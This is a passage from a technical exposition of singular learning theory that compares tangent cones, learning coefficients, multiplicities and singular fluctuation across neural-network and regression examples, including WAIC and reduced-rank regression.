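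f(x, xs) = x^M (f_M(1, s) + x f_{M+1}(1, s) + …).

The lifted curve is the set where the bracket vanishes. On the exceptional curve x = 0, only the first term of the bracket remains, so the lifted curve meets the exceptional curve at the slopes s where f_M(1, s) = 0. These are the slopes of the lines in the algebraic cone. The other coordinate patch covers the vertical direction in the same way.

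For the node, the lifted curve s² = 1 + x meets the exceptional curve at s = 1 and s = −1, so one blow-up separates the two branches. For the cusp, the lifted curve is the parabola s² = x, which touches the exceptional curve from the side where x ≥ 0, so the cusp's tangent cone is a ray.

If K = f², the first exceptional curve has the ratio 2/(2M) = 1/M. When f_M has no repeated factor and M is at least 2, no further blow-up is needed and λ = 1/M, so the lowest-degree part determines λ. If f_M has a repeated factor, such as y² for the cusp, later blow-ups can lower the minimum ratio, and the cone contains no information about those blow-ups.

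### Comparing cones with learning coefficients

The solution sets of K = (y² − x³)² and K = (y² − x⁵)² both have the ray as their tangent cone and the doubled line as their algebraic cone, but their learning coefficients differ. The resolution of the cusp gave λ = 5/12 for the first. For the second, replacing (x, y) by (t²x, t⁵y) multiplies K by t²⁰ and areas by t⁷, so λ = 7/20. More generally, K = (y² − x^q)² has the same cones and λ = 1/4 + 1/(2q) for every odd q ≥ 3, so infinitely many learning coefficients are compatible with the same cones.

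The gap between each curve's two branches explains the difference. At x = 0.01 it is 0.002 for the first curve and 0.00002 for the second. K is very small between such close branches, and this adds volume. The tangent cone depends only on whether the gap shrinks faster than x, whereas λ depends on how much faster it shrinks.

A singular set can have the same tangent cone as a smooth line. Drton mentions the curve y² = x⁴, which consists of the parabolas y = x² and y = −x² touching at the origin. Its tangent cone there is the x-axis, the same as for the line y = 0, but λ is 3/8 for K = (y² − x⁴)² and 1/2 for K = y².

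Conversely, solution sets with the same learning coefficient can have different tangent cones. At the node, K = (y² − x² − x³)² becomes u²v² in the coordinates u = y − x√(1 + x) and v = y + x√(1 + x), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A smooth line with K = y² also has λ = 1/2, but it has m = 1 and its tangent cone is one line instead of two.

| K near the origin | Solution set | Tangent cone | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
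| y² | Line | One line | 1/2 | 1 |
| (y² − x² − x³)² | Node | Two lines | 1/2 | 2 |
| x⁴y² | Two crossing lines | Two lines | 1/4 | 1 |
| (y² − x⁴)² | Two touching parabolas | One line | 3/8 | 1 |
| (y² − x³)² | Cusp | Ray | 5/12 | 1 |
| (y² − x⁵)² | Sharper cusp | Ray | 7/20 | 1 |

So neither invariant determines the other. The cone sometimes distinguishes points that λ and m do not, such as the two points of a⁴b² = 0. When the cone consists of four lines through a point, it also determines the cross-ratio of their slopes, which can vary continuously and is unchanged by invertible linear maps. If K is the square of the product of four distinct linear factors, then λ = 1/4 and m = 1 whatever the cross-ratio is.

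A basic weakness of the cone is that it depends only on the solution set, not on how K grows away from it. For example, K = a²b² and K = a⁴b² vanish on the same two lines and have the same cone at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

### The cone of the function space

A second tangent cone belongs to the network's function space, which is the set of all functions the network can compute for some choice of weights. The true function is one point of this set, and the solution set consists of all the parameters that map to it.

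Either the solution set or the function space can be singular while the other is smooth. The network f(x) = abx can compute every multiple of x, so its function space is a line, which is smooth at the zero function. But the solution set for the zero function is a pair of lines, which is singular where they cross.

The reverse case occurs in a network with one weight t that computes (t² − 1)x₁ + t(t² − 1)x₂ from two inputs. As t varies, the two coefficients trace out the node through a parametrisation that Drton gives. Both t = 1 and t = −1 produce the zero function, and K grows quadratically at each, so both are regular points with λ = 1/2. The tangent cone of the function space at zero nevertheless consists of two lines, one from each value of t.

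A network that computes t²x₁ + t³x₂ instead has the cusp as its function space. Only t = 0 gives the zero function, and K grows like t⁴ there, so λ = 1/4. Graziani proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, nodes in the function space of a polynomial network leave λ and m unchanged, while cusps lower λ.

Two parameters that compute the same function correspond to the same point of the function space, so they share the tangent cone at that point. The cone can distinguish them only if one restricts it to the functions reached from a small neighbourhood of each parameter. In the node example, this restriction gives different lines for t = 1 and t = −1. K alone does not contain this information about which functions lie near the solution.

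### The likelihood ratio statistic

The function-space cone has a standard role in statistical tests of whether a smaller model is adequate. Suppose a set S of distributions lies inside a larger model with k parameters. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference between the highest log-likelihood in the larger model and the highest in S. A large value is evidence that the true distribution is not in S.

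Drton's theorem, which builds on a result of Herman Chernoff, gives the limiting distribution when the truth does lie in S. In coordinates where the Fisher information matrix at the truth is the identity, the statistic converges to

the minimum of ‖Z − τ‖² over all τ in the tangent cone of S at the truth,

where Z is a vector of k independent standard Gaussian variables. The limit is the squared distance from random noise to the cone. With n data points, the estimate in the larger model misses the truth by an amount of order 1/√n. If we magnify by √n, the error becomes Z and the set S approaches its tangent cone.

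The theorem has three conditions:

- The larger model must be regular at the truth. The truth must be an interior point with an invertible Fisher matrix, the log-likelihood must vary smoothly enough nearby, and the maximum-likelihood estimate must converge to the truth.
- The maximum-likelihood estimate within S must also converge to the truth.
- Every vector in the tangent cone must be the starting velocity of some curve in S. Drton proves that this holds for every set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

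Drton illustrates the result with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose mean is hypothesized to lie on a given curve. At a smooth point the cone is a line, and the limit is a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of one squared standard Gaussian). At the node the cone is a pair of lines, and the limit is the smaller of two independent such variables, because the distance is measured to the nearer line. At the cusp the cone is a ray. Half the time the noise falls on the ray's side of the tip, and its squared distance to the ray is the square of one Gaussian coordinate. Otherwise the nearest point is the tip, and the squared distance is the sum of both squared coordinates. The limit is therefore an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with one and two degrees of freedom.

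These differences change how often a test rejects a true hypothesis. With the usual cut-off of 3.84, the rate is 5% at a smooth point, 9.8% at the cusp and 0.25% at the node. However, the test statistic has the same limit at the singularity of y² = x⁴ as at a smooth point, because the tangent cone is a full line in both cases. It also has the same limit for y² = x³ as for y² = x⁵.

Drton found similar distortions in factor analysis with one hidden factor and four measured variables. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the usual p-values were too small when the factor affected two of the variables and too large when it affected only one.

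The limiting distribution in the theorem jumps when the truth moves from a singular point to a smooth point next to it, because the tangent cone jumps. At any fixed sample size, however, the actual distribution of the statistic changes gradually. To address this, *Hypothesis testing near singularities and boundaries* (Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes, 2018) magnifies S by √n and measures the distance from the noise to the magnified set rather than to its tangent cone.

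They tested this on a model of how three species are related. The three possible evolutionary trees correspond to three line segments that meet at one point, where all three gene trees are equally likely. They simulated a million data sets for each setting, with the true parameter either at the meeting point or about one standard deviation from it. The standard chi-square test rejected too rarely in both positions, even with a million observations per data set. Their approximation gave nearly correct p-values with 30 observations.

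For networks, the first of Drton's conditions is the most restrictive. Polynomial networks of a fixed architecture satisfy it under Gaussian noise and suitable inputs, because their functions lie in a finite-dimensional vector space of polynomials, which serves as the larger model. For other activations, there may be no such space. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) reports Kenji Fukumizu's result that, for certain multilayer perceptrons, the statistic grows like log n and so has no limiting distribution.

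### Amari's cone models and Watanabe's formulas

Shun-ichi Amari and his collaborators studied cones in function spaces from about 2001. One of their examples is a single hidden unit that computes v tanh(w·x), where w is a vector of weights. Every parameter with v = 0 or w = 0 gives the zero function. If we merge all parameters that give the same function, this set becomes a single point, and the rest of the function space spreads out from it like a cone.

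To obtain exact results, they replaced the network with a Gaussian whose mean lies on a double cone in d + 2 dimensions. A parameter ξ measures the signed distance from the apex, a point on a d-dimensional sphere specifies the direction, and a constant c sets how wide the cone opens. Suppose the true mean is at the apex. Maximum likelihood then picks the point of the cone nearest to the sample mean, and for large d its expected prediction error is approximately

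(1 + 2c√(2d/π) + c²(d + 1)) / (2n(1 + c²)).

A narrow cone behaves like a model with one parameter, and a wide cone like a regular model with d + 1 parameters. Amari and colleagues found an error of 1/(2n) for Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior on ξ and on the directions, regardless of c and d. By comparison, the maximum-likelihood error is about 30/n when c = 1 and d = 100.

The learning coefficient explains the Bayesian result. In every direction K = ξ²/2, so λ = 1/2, and the general formula λ/n gives 1/(2n). Jeffreys' prior has density proportional to |ξ|^d, so the exponent h = d and λ = (d + 1)/2. The resulting error, (d + 1)/(2n), agrees with the one Amari and colleagues derived directly.

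In Watanabe's asymptotic formulas, λ and m come from the full resolution of K together with the prior, and the formulas do not use the tangent cone of either the solution set or the function space. Tangent cones are used in the theory of maximum likelihood, where the estimate is a single best-fitting point and the shape of the function space around the truth determines how far noise can move the estimate.

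Amari's group was also interested in how singular points affect training. In *Towards Modeling and Resolving Singular Parameter Spaces using Stratifolds*, Esser and Nielsen (2021) later ran gradient descent on the double cone, starting on one half with the target on the other. It got stuck at the apex, but not when they replaced the cone with a smooth surface that has a narrow neck instead of an apex.

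### Singular points in the function spaces of networks

In linear networks with a narrow hidden layer, the singular points of the function space are exactly the matrices whose rank is less than that layer's width, so a smaller network could compute each of them. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) extends part of this result to networks with polynomial activations.

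Shahverdi and colleagues consider subnetworks, in which some hidden neurons have outgoing weights that are all zero. Such a neuron contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can vary without changing the function. But making its outgoing weights slightly nonzero adds a small multiple of its response, which depends on the incoming weights, so each choice of incoming weights gives a tangent direction at the same function. They prove that these directions span more dimensions than the function space has, which is impossible at a smooth point. The proof requires an activation with enough nonzero coefficients and a condition on the layer widths.

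For convolutional networks, which apply the same short filter at every position of the input, Shahverdi and colleagues show by contrast that each nonzero function comes from finitely many parameters, and that the map from parameters to functions has full rank at each of them. They assume a generic polynomial activation of high degree with no constant term. Every singular point of the function space other than the zero function is therefore a self-intersection. Each of these points comes from a subnetwork with shorter filters, but the parameters that map to it are regular points in the sense of singular learning theory. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore call the two notions of singularity "different and incomparable".

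They left open whether subnetworks account for every singular point of a fully connected network. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that they do not. His smallest example has two inputs, two outputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a squaring activation. It computes (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

The network can do this in more than one way because (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)². The second hidden layer squares two quantities, and the output layer combines the squares. Any two of the three squares in the identity determine the third, so the network can square x² + y² and x² − y², or x² + y² and 2xy. Squaring x² − y² and 2xy would need complex weights in the first layer. Graziani proves that there are exactly three solutions up to rescaling and reordering the neurons, and that none has an inactive or redundant neuron.

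The function space has eight dimensions, but the tangent spaces at two of the solutions together span at least nine, so the function is a singular point of that space. With real weights, the tangent cone there contains a different eight-dimensional space for each of the two methods of calculation. At the parameters for either method, K is a sum of eight squares in suitable coordinates, so λ = 4 and m = 1.

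## Singular fluctuation and what it adds

The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m depend only on how K grows near the solution set. Watanabe's theory has one more invariant, the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much the model's predictions still vary under the posterior when n is large. It determines how far the error on the training data falls below the error on new data. Parameters with the same λ and m can differ in ν, and so can models with the same function K.

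### The functional variance

The posterior at inverse temperature β multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to the power β. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and letting β grow without limit gives maximum likelihood. For data points x₁, …, x_n, the functional variance is

V_n = Var_w[log p(x₁|w)] + … + Var_w[log p(x_n|w)],

where Var_w is the variance when w is drawn from the posterior. Each term measures how much the posterior still disagrees about the probability of one data point. The expectation of V_n over data sets tends to a limit, and ν(β) is β/2 times that limit. In other words, the expected functional variance tends to 2ν/β.

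The simplest case is a Gaussian with unknown mean u, noise variance 1 and true mean zero. For large n, the posterior for u at β = 1 is approximately Gaussian, centered on the sample mean with variance 1/n. The log-likelihood of x_i is x_i u − u²/2 plus a term that does not involve u. The posterior variance of x_i u is x_i²/n, and summing over the data gives the average of x_i², which tends to 1. The contribution of u²/2 vanishes as n grows, so V_n tends to 1 and ν = 1/2.

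V_n is also the sum of the diagonal entries of an n × n matrix whose (i, j) entry is the posterior covariance between the log-likelihoods of data points i and j. The loss kernel, which researchers have measured on trained networks, is a matrix of this kind. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, compares ν to specific heat, which depends on the variance of a physical system's total energy. The statistical counterpart of that variance is the sum of all the matrix entries, but Plummer equates it with the sum of the diagonal. The two sums differ even in a regular model with d parameters, where at β = 1 the diagonal sums to d and the full matrix to d/2.

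### Four errors

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) compares two ways of predicting with a posterior. Bayes prediction uses the average of p(x|w) over the posterior. Gibbs prediction uses p(x|w) for a single parameter w drawn from the posterior, and its error is averaged over such draws. Each method has an error on new data, the generalisation error, and an error on the n training points, the training error. All four errors are differences from the log-likelihood of the true distribution, so a training error is negative when the model fits the sample better than the true distribution does.

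If the model contains the true distribution, the expected errors are, up to terms smaller than 1/n:

| Prediction | Generalisation error | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n | ((λ − ν)/β − ν)/n |
| Gibbs | (λ/β + ν)/n | (λ/β − ν)/n |

The gap between the two columns is 2ν/n for both methods at every β. At β = 1, the Bayes errors simplify to λ/n on new data and (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data. If two solutions have the same λ but different ν, Bayes prediction near either has the same expected error on new data, but the solution with the larger ν fits the training data more closely. Gibbs prediction has an expected error of (λ + ν)/n on new data, so the solution with the larger ν also does worse there.

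On both new data and training data, the Gibbs error exceeds the Bayes error by ν/(βn) on average, because averaging over the posterior raises the log-likelihood of a data point by about half the posterior variance of that log-likelihood. Averaged over the training data, the improvement is V_n/(2n), whose expectation is ν/(βn) to leading order. Watanabe proves that the improvement on new data matches the improvement on training data for each large data set, not only on average.

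The sum of the two Gibbs errors is 2λ/(βn), which does not involve ν. In a simulation, where the true distribution is known, one can obtain λ from this sum and ν from the difference between the Gibbs and Bayes errors.

In a singular model, unlike a regular one, ν can vary with β. For a single parameter w with K proportional to w⁴, Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, finds that ν rises from 0.157 at β = 1/2 to 0.193 at β = 2. All values of ν below are for β = 1.

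### WAIC

The generalisation error is usually the quantity of interest, but calculating it requires the true distribution. The training loss and V_n require only the data and samples from the posterior. At β = 1 the expected gap is 2ν/n, and V_n has expectation close to 2ν, so adding V_n/n to the training loss corrects for the gap. The result is the widely applicable information criterion,

WAIC = T_n + V_n/n,

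where T_n is the training loss of the Bayes prediction, the average of −log p(x_i) under the averaged distribution. The expected WAIC equals the expected loss on new data up to an error smaller than 1/n. No one has to know λ, ν or the location of the singularities to use it.

Akaike's criterion, AIC, adds d/n to the training loss of the maximum-likelihood estimate. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V_n tends to d, so WAIC makes the same correction. The parameter count is the wrong penalty when V_n is well below d, as can happen in a singular model. According to Watanabe, leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from the others, gives the same answer as WAIC to this order.

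Watanabe originally wrote the correction as twice the difference between the Gibbs and Bayes training losses, which is V_n/n to leading order. He tested it on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3, using 25 data sets of 500 points each. With three hidden units, the theoretical generalisation error was 0.0270, the measured mean was 0.0284, and the WAIC estimate averaged 0.0251. With six, the corresponding figures were 0.0340, 0.0350 and 0.0314.

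The estimate was between 9% and 12% too low for every width that could represent the truth, but it ranked the widths correctly. Its standard deviation across data sets was more than a quarter of its mean. Watanabe notes that the standard deviation of AIC is not small either, even in regular models. The correction d/n in AIC is a fixed number, so AIC's spread comes entirely from the training loss, and the same may be true of WAIC.

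### Regular and quasi-regular models

In a regular model that contains the truth, ν = λ = d/2. For a regular model that does not, Watanabe gives ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2, where I is the matrix of expected products of the log-likelihood's first derivatives at the best parameter, and J is the Hessian of the expected loss there. The learning coefficient λ is still d/2, so ν can differ from λ in a poorly fitting model even without a singularity.

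The earliest exact values for singular models came from Yamada and Watanabe (2011), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*. They divide the d parameters into g groups that have no parameter in common, and write u_j for the product of the parameters in group j. The model is quasi-regular if

c₁(u₁² + … + u_g²) ≤ K ≤ c₂(u₁² + … + u_g²)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. For any prior that is positive everywhere, they prove that

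λ = ν = g/2 and m = d − g + 1.

One of their examples is the regression function ax² + b tanh(cx) with true function zero. The groups are {a} and {b, c}, because K is comparable to a² + (bc)². So g = 2, which gives λ = ν = 1 and m = 2.

The theorem no longer applies to the model if x² is replaced by x. For small c, tanh(cx) is close to cx, so ax + b tanh(cx) depends mostly on a + bc. K is then comparable to (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. These bounds imply λ = 2/3 and m = 1, but the theorem gives no value for ν.

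The proof of the theorem uses the products u_j as new parameters. For large n, the posterior concentrates where the products are of order 1/√n. On that scale, the prior volume of weights that give a particular set of products is almost the same for every set. It contains a factor (log n)^(m−1), which cancels when we normalise the posterior. This leaves the Gaussian posterior of a regular model with g parameters, so ν = g/2.

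This determines ν for the network f(x) = abx with true function zero. Here d = 2 and g = 1, so ν = 1/2 at the origin, where both weights are zero. At (1, 0), where only b is zero, ν is also 1/2 in the limit of a small neighbourhood. ν is therefore the same at both parameters, although their multiplicities differ. The same is true of longer chains of weights, where ν stays at 1/2 however many weights are zero.

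Few exact values of ν are known outside the quasi-regular class. Resolution of singularities gives a formula for λ in terms of exponents, but nobody has found a comparable formula for ν. Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, described the relation between ν and singularity theory as unknown. Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024), in *Statistical inference for quantum singular models*, still described the geometrical meaning of ν as unknown.

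### What K leaves out

Watanabe's proof shows what extra information ν contains. Let f(x, w) = log(q(x)/p(x|w)) be the log-likelihood ratio for a single data point x. Its average over x is K(w). After a resolution of singularities, K is the square of a product of powers u^k = u₁^(k₁)⋯u_d^(k_d), and the log-likelihood ratio has the form

f(x, g(u)) = a(x, u) u^k.

Both f and K are zero on the solution set, but a(x, u) is still defined there. It describes how the log-likelihood of the data point x begins to change as the parameter moves off the solution set at u.

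The data affect the posterior through a normalised sum of these functions over the sample, which for large n becomes a Gaussian random function ξ(u). At a fixed place u on the resolved solution set, the posterior density of the rescaled divergence t = nK is proportional to

t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t ξ(u)).

The covariance of the noise between two points u and v on the resolved solution set is the average of a(x, u)a(x, v) over the data. When u = v, this average is 2 for every model. When u and v differ, it depends on whether leaving the solution set at u changes the same predictions as leaving it at v. The exponent λ comes from K, which does not contain these covariances because it is an average over the data at one parameter at a time. The covariances affect ν but not λ or m.

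### Squared parameters

As a concrete example of calculating ν, suppose that each observation is a vector μ(w) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and that the true mean is zero. Then K = |μ(w)|²/2. By the same reasoning as for a single Gaussian mean, V_n is approximately n times the posterior variance of μ(w), summed over its coordinates. Watanabe defines ν for regression problems directly through this kind of variance.

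Let θ = √n μ(w), and let Z be √n times the sample mean, so that Z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. The likelihood is then proportional to exp(−|θ|²/2 + θ·Z), and

ν = ½ × the average over Z of the total posterior variance of θ.

We can use this to compare two models, each with two parameters and a uniform prior. The squared model has mean (w², v²). The linear model has mean (u, 0) and a parameter v that has no effect. For the squared model, K = (w⁴ + v⁴)/2, and each parameter contributes 1/4 to λ. For the linear model, K = u²/2. Both models have λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at the origin.

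In the linear model θ has a single nonzero coordinate. Given Z, that coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, so ν = 1/2.

In the squared model the two coordinates are independent, so we can treat them one at a time. Consider θ = √n w², which cannot be negative. A uniform prior on w gives θ a prior density proportional to θ^(−1/2), so the posterior density for θ > 0 is proportional to

θ^(−1/2) exp(−θ²/2 + θZ).

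Half the variance of this distribution, averaged over Z, has no known elementary formula. Shirodkar obtained about 0.173 numerically, and integrating the density above gives the same figure. Setting Z to zero instead of averaging over it would give only 0.136. With two such coordinates, ν is about 0.35.

The squared model has the smaller ν because its outputs cannot be negative. When the noise in the sample mean is negative, the posterior concentrates near zero and varies little. At β = 1 the expected Bayes error on new data is 0.5/n for both models, but the expected training error is about −0.19/n for the squared model and −0.5/n for the linear one.

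Other invariants also separate these models. The squared model's solution set is a single point, and the linear model's is a line.

### One input weight and two output weights

The next comparison is between two parameters of a single network. The network has one input weight a and two output weights b₁ and b₂. Its mean output for an input of 1 is (ab₁, ab₂). The true mean is again zero, so K = a²(b₁² + b₂²)/2.

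The network computes the zero function whenever a = 0, whatever the output weights are. Near a point with a = 0 and b ≠ 0, K grows like a² times a positive constant, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the origin, the factor a² still has the ratio 1/2, and blowing up b = 0 gives a curve of directions with 2k = 2 and h = 1, whose ratio is 1. The minimum is 1/2 and only the factor a² attains it, so λ and m are unchanged. The quasi-regular theorem does not apply at the origin because the products ab₁ and ab₂ share the weight a, so we calculate ν here instead of taking it from a publication.

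Write b in polar coordinates as b = r e(φ), where e(φ) = (cos φ, sin φ), and let s = √n ar. Then θ = s e(φ). Polar coordinates contribute a factor r to the volume element, and replacing a by s contributes 1/(√n r). The two factors of r cancel:

da db₁ db₂ = (1/√n) ds dr dφ.

We assume a uniform prior and let b range over a disc centred at zero. For large n, s can take any real value and every direction φ has equal prior weight. The radius r does not appear in the likelihood, so the posterior over s and φ is proportional to exp(−s²/2 + s e(φ)·Z).

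The normalising constant F(Z) is the integral of this expression over s and φ. Integrating over s leaves the integral of exp((e(φ)·Z)²/2) over the circle. With t = |Z|²/4, this gives

F(Z) = constant × e^t I₀(t).

Here I₀ is a modified Bessel function, equal to the average of exp(t cos φ) over the circle. Its derivative is the modified Bessel function I₁.

The posterior mean of θ is the gradient of log F(Z), and the derivative of that mean with respect to Z is the posterior covariance matrix of θ. Integration by parts against the Gaussian density of Z therefore shows that the average total variance of θ equals the average of Z·∇log F(Z). Since t is proportional to |Z|², this product is 2t times the derivative of log F with respect to t, so

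2ν = the average of 2t(1 + I₁(t)/I₀(t)).

For two independent standard Gaussian variables, |Z|²/2 has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so t has density 2e^(−2t). Hence

2ν = ∫ 4t e^(−2t) (1 + I₁(t)/I₀(t)) dt,

with t running from zero to infinity. The integral of 4t e^(−2t) alone is 1. If we define

S = ∫ 4t e^(−2t) (1 − I₁(t)/I₀(t)) dt,

then 2ν = 2 − S, and so ν = 1 − S/2.

Numerical integration gives S ≈ 0.60 and therefore ν ≈ 0.70. The total posterior variance of θ provides a separate check. For a given Z, it is 1 + t(1 − (I₁(t)/I₀(t))²), and its numerical average over t is about 1.40, which is twice 0.70.

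Near a point with a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the calculation is the same except that φ stays within a narrow range around the direction of b. If φ were fixed, θ would move along a single line with variance 1, and ν would be exactly 1/2. Expanding for small angles gives ν ≈ 1/2 + σ², where σ² is the variance of φ over the neighbourhood. This is about 0.5025 for a disc of radius 0.1 around b = (1, 0), and it tends to 1/2 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

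| Mean output | Parameter | λ | m | ν | n × training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 0) | u = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (w², v²) | w = v = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| (ab₁, ab₂) | a = 0, b ≠ 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (ab₁, ab₂) | a = b₁ = b₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.90 |

The difference within the network comes from the directions in which its output can move. Near a fixed b ≠ 0, changing a moves the output along one line, so the posterior can fit the noise in the sample mean only along that line. Near the origin, the posterior spreads over output weights that point in every direction. These weights all give the zero function when a = 0, but their predictions differ when a is nonzero. The posterior can put more probability on the directions that fit the noise, which lowers the training error without improving predictions on new data.

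The limit of V_n at the origin depends on the data set. It is close to 1 when the sample mean is unusually near zero, and about 2 when the sample mean is far from zero. It is below 1.34 for half of all data sets. At the point with b ≠ 0, V_n tends to 1 for every data set as the neighbourhood shrinks. A single data set may therefore not be enough to distinguish the two parameters, even if we calculate V_n exactly.

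### Two models with the same K

The solution set also distinguishes the origin from the other point of this network, because the line b = 0 meets the plane a = 0 only at the origin. To isolate what ν adds, we need two models with exactly the same K. Take the mean outputs

(a(b₁² + b₂²), 0) and (a(b₁² − b₂²), 2ab₁b₂).

Each has squared length a²(b₁² + b₂²)², so both models have K = a²(b₁² + b₂²)²/2. They therefore share the solution set, the whole zeta function and every other quantity computed from K and the prior. At the origin, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, because the divisor a = 0 and the exceptional divisor from blowing up b = 0 both have the ratio 1/2.

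In polar coordinates, let s = √n ar². The model with mean (a(b₁² + b₂²), 0) has θ = (s, 0), so its output always moves along the same line and ν = 1/2. The other model has θ = s e(2φ). As φ goes once around the circle, the output direction goes around twice, so every direction again has equal weight. The calculation for the network (ab₁, ab₂) therefore also applies here and gives ν ≈ 0.70.

So ν can separate models that no invariant of K can separate. However, convergence to the limit is slow, because the multiplicity of 2 contributes a factor of log n to the posterior integral and the corrections to ν shrink only like 1/log n.

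### The prior and the neighbourhood

Yamada and Watanabe state that ν is invariant under a change of coordinates if the prior is transformed along with the parameters. This condition matters more for ν than for λ, because any two priors that are positive near the solution set give the same λ but can give different values of ν.

In the network (ab₁, ab₂), ν is 0.70 at the origin for a disc of any radius in the plane of output weights. If we replace the disc with a long ellipse along the b₁ axis, most of the prior weight lies in directions close to that axis, and ν falls toward 1/2 as the ellipse gets longer. A prior that favours one output has the same effect. A local value of ν at such a point is therefore meaningful only if we specify the prior and the shape of the neighbourhood.

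The pair of models with equal K does not have this problem in the limit. As n grows, the factor log n comes from parameters ever closer to the origin, so the prior's behaviour farther away stops mattering.

At regular points, ν adds no information beyond λ. Suppose k independent directions leave the solution set at such a point, so that λ = k/2. Within a small enough neighbourhood, leaving the solution set changes the predictions in nearly the same k ways everywhere. The posterior over those changes is then nearly a k-dimensional Gaussian, and ν tends to k/2 as the neighbourhood shrinks. In a neighbourhood of fixed size, ν can exceed k/2 if leaving the solution set affects different predictions at different points along it. The size of the excess depends on both the network and the neighbourhood chosen.

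## Reduced-rank regression worked out

Reduced-rank regression is linear regression whose coefficient matrix is a product BA of two smaller matrices, which makes it a linear network with one hidden layer. It is one of the few layered models with exact formulas for λ and m for all layer widths. Even with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the network has several kinds of solution with the same λ and m, and we can compute other invariants for each kind by hand.

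### The model and its symmetry

The model is y = BAx + Gaussian noise, with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, so A is an H × M matrix and B is an N × H matrix. The true matrix C has rank r ≤ H. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) studies the same product in low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes large networks by adding BA to a frozen weight matrix.

If no linear combination of the inputs is always zero, K lies between two constant multiples of ‖BA − C‖², the sum of the squared entries of BA − C. Both functions have the same λ, m and Hessian rank on the solution set, so we can work with ‖BA − C‖², which is simpler.

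For any invertible H × H matrix G, replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged. When r = H, this symmetry generates all the solutions near any given solution. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) proves this for equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The symmetry has H² dimensions, and K grows quadratically in the other H(M + N) − H² directions, so every solution is a regular point with λ = H(M + N − H)/2 and m = 1. Singular points appear only when r < H, which means the network has more hidden units than it needs.

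### The Aoyagi–Watanabe formulas

Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ and m for all values of M, H, N and r. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates the theorem in four cases. Let

S = 2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²,

and call the widths balanced if none of the inequalities in the last three rows of this table holds.

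| Widths | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, M + H + N + r even | S/8 | 1 |
| Balanced, M + H + N + r odd | (S + 1)/8 | 2 |
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |

So m is 2 exactly when the widths are balanced and M + H + N + r is odd. In the last row, the hidden layer is so wide that λ equals its value for ordinary linear regression with MN free coefficients. More hidden units then add parameters without raising λ.

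The formulas are easier to remember in another form. Write λ₀(M, H, N) for the coefficient when the true matrix is zero. Then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ₀(M − r, H − r, N − r).

If one of the three widths in λ₀ exceeds the sum of the other two, λ₀ is half the product of those two. Otherwise it is (2MH + 2HN + 2MN − M² − H² − N²)/8, plus 1/8 if the sum of the widths is odd. Substituting these values of λ₀ into the expression for λ reproduces all five rows of the table.

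With 3 inputs, 3 hidden units and 5 outputs, λ is 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 and 15/2 for true ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, while half the number of parameters is 12. The multiplicity is 2 for rank 0 and 1 for the others. Using λ to choose the rank is circular, because the penalty depends on the true rank. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out this problem and proposes a modified criterion to avoid it.

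### From rank r to rank zero

The proof begins by removing the part of the problem that behaves like regular regression. In suitable input and output coordinates, C has an r × r identity matrix in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Near a solution, the corresponding block of BA is close to the identity and therefore invertible. The r(M + N − r) entries in the first r rows or first r columns of BA can vary independently, and each contributes a square to K and 1/2 to λ.

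We can use the invertible block to clear the rest of its rows and columns. This leaves a product B′A′ whose true value is zero, with M − r inputs, H − r hidden units and N − r outputs. This product accounts for the λ₀ term.

For a zero true matrix, local λ is smallest at A = B = 0. For any solution of BA = 0, B maps every hidden direction in the image of A to zero. Let G multiply those directions by a small number t and a complementary set of directions by 1/t. Then GA = tA and BG⁻¹ = tB, so the symmetry moves the solution as close to zero as we like without changing its local λ. Local λ at a point is never larger than at solutions sufficiently close to it, so λ at A = B = 0 is at most λ at the original solution.

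### The repeated blow-up

We still need to resolve ‖BA‖² at A = B = 0. Aoyagi gives a recursive blow-up for a related family of matrix singularities, and a similar recursion works here.

We first blow up the set A = 0. In each patch, A = uA′, where one entry of A′ equals 1. This substitution extracts a factor u² from K and has Jacobian u^(HM−1), so the exceptional hypersurface u = 0 has the ratio HM/2.

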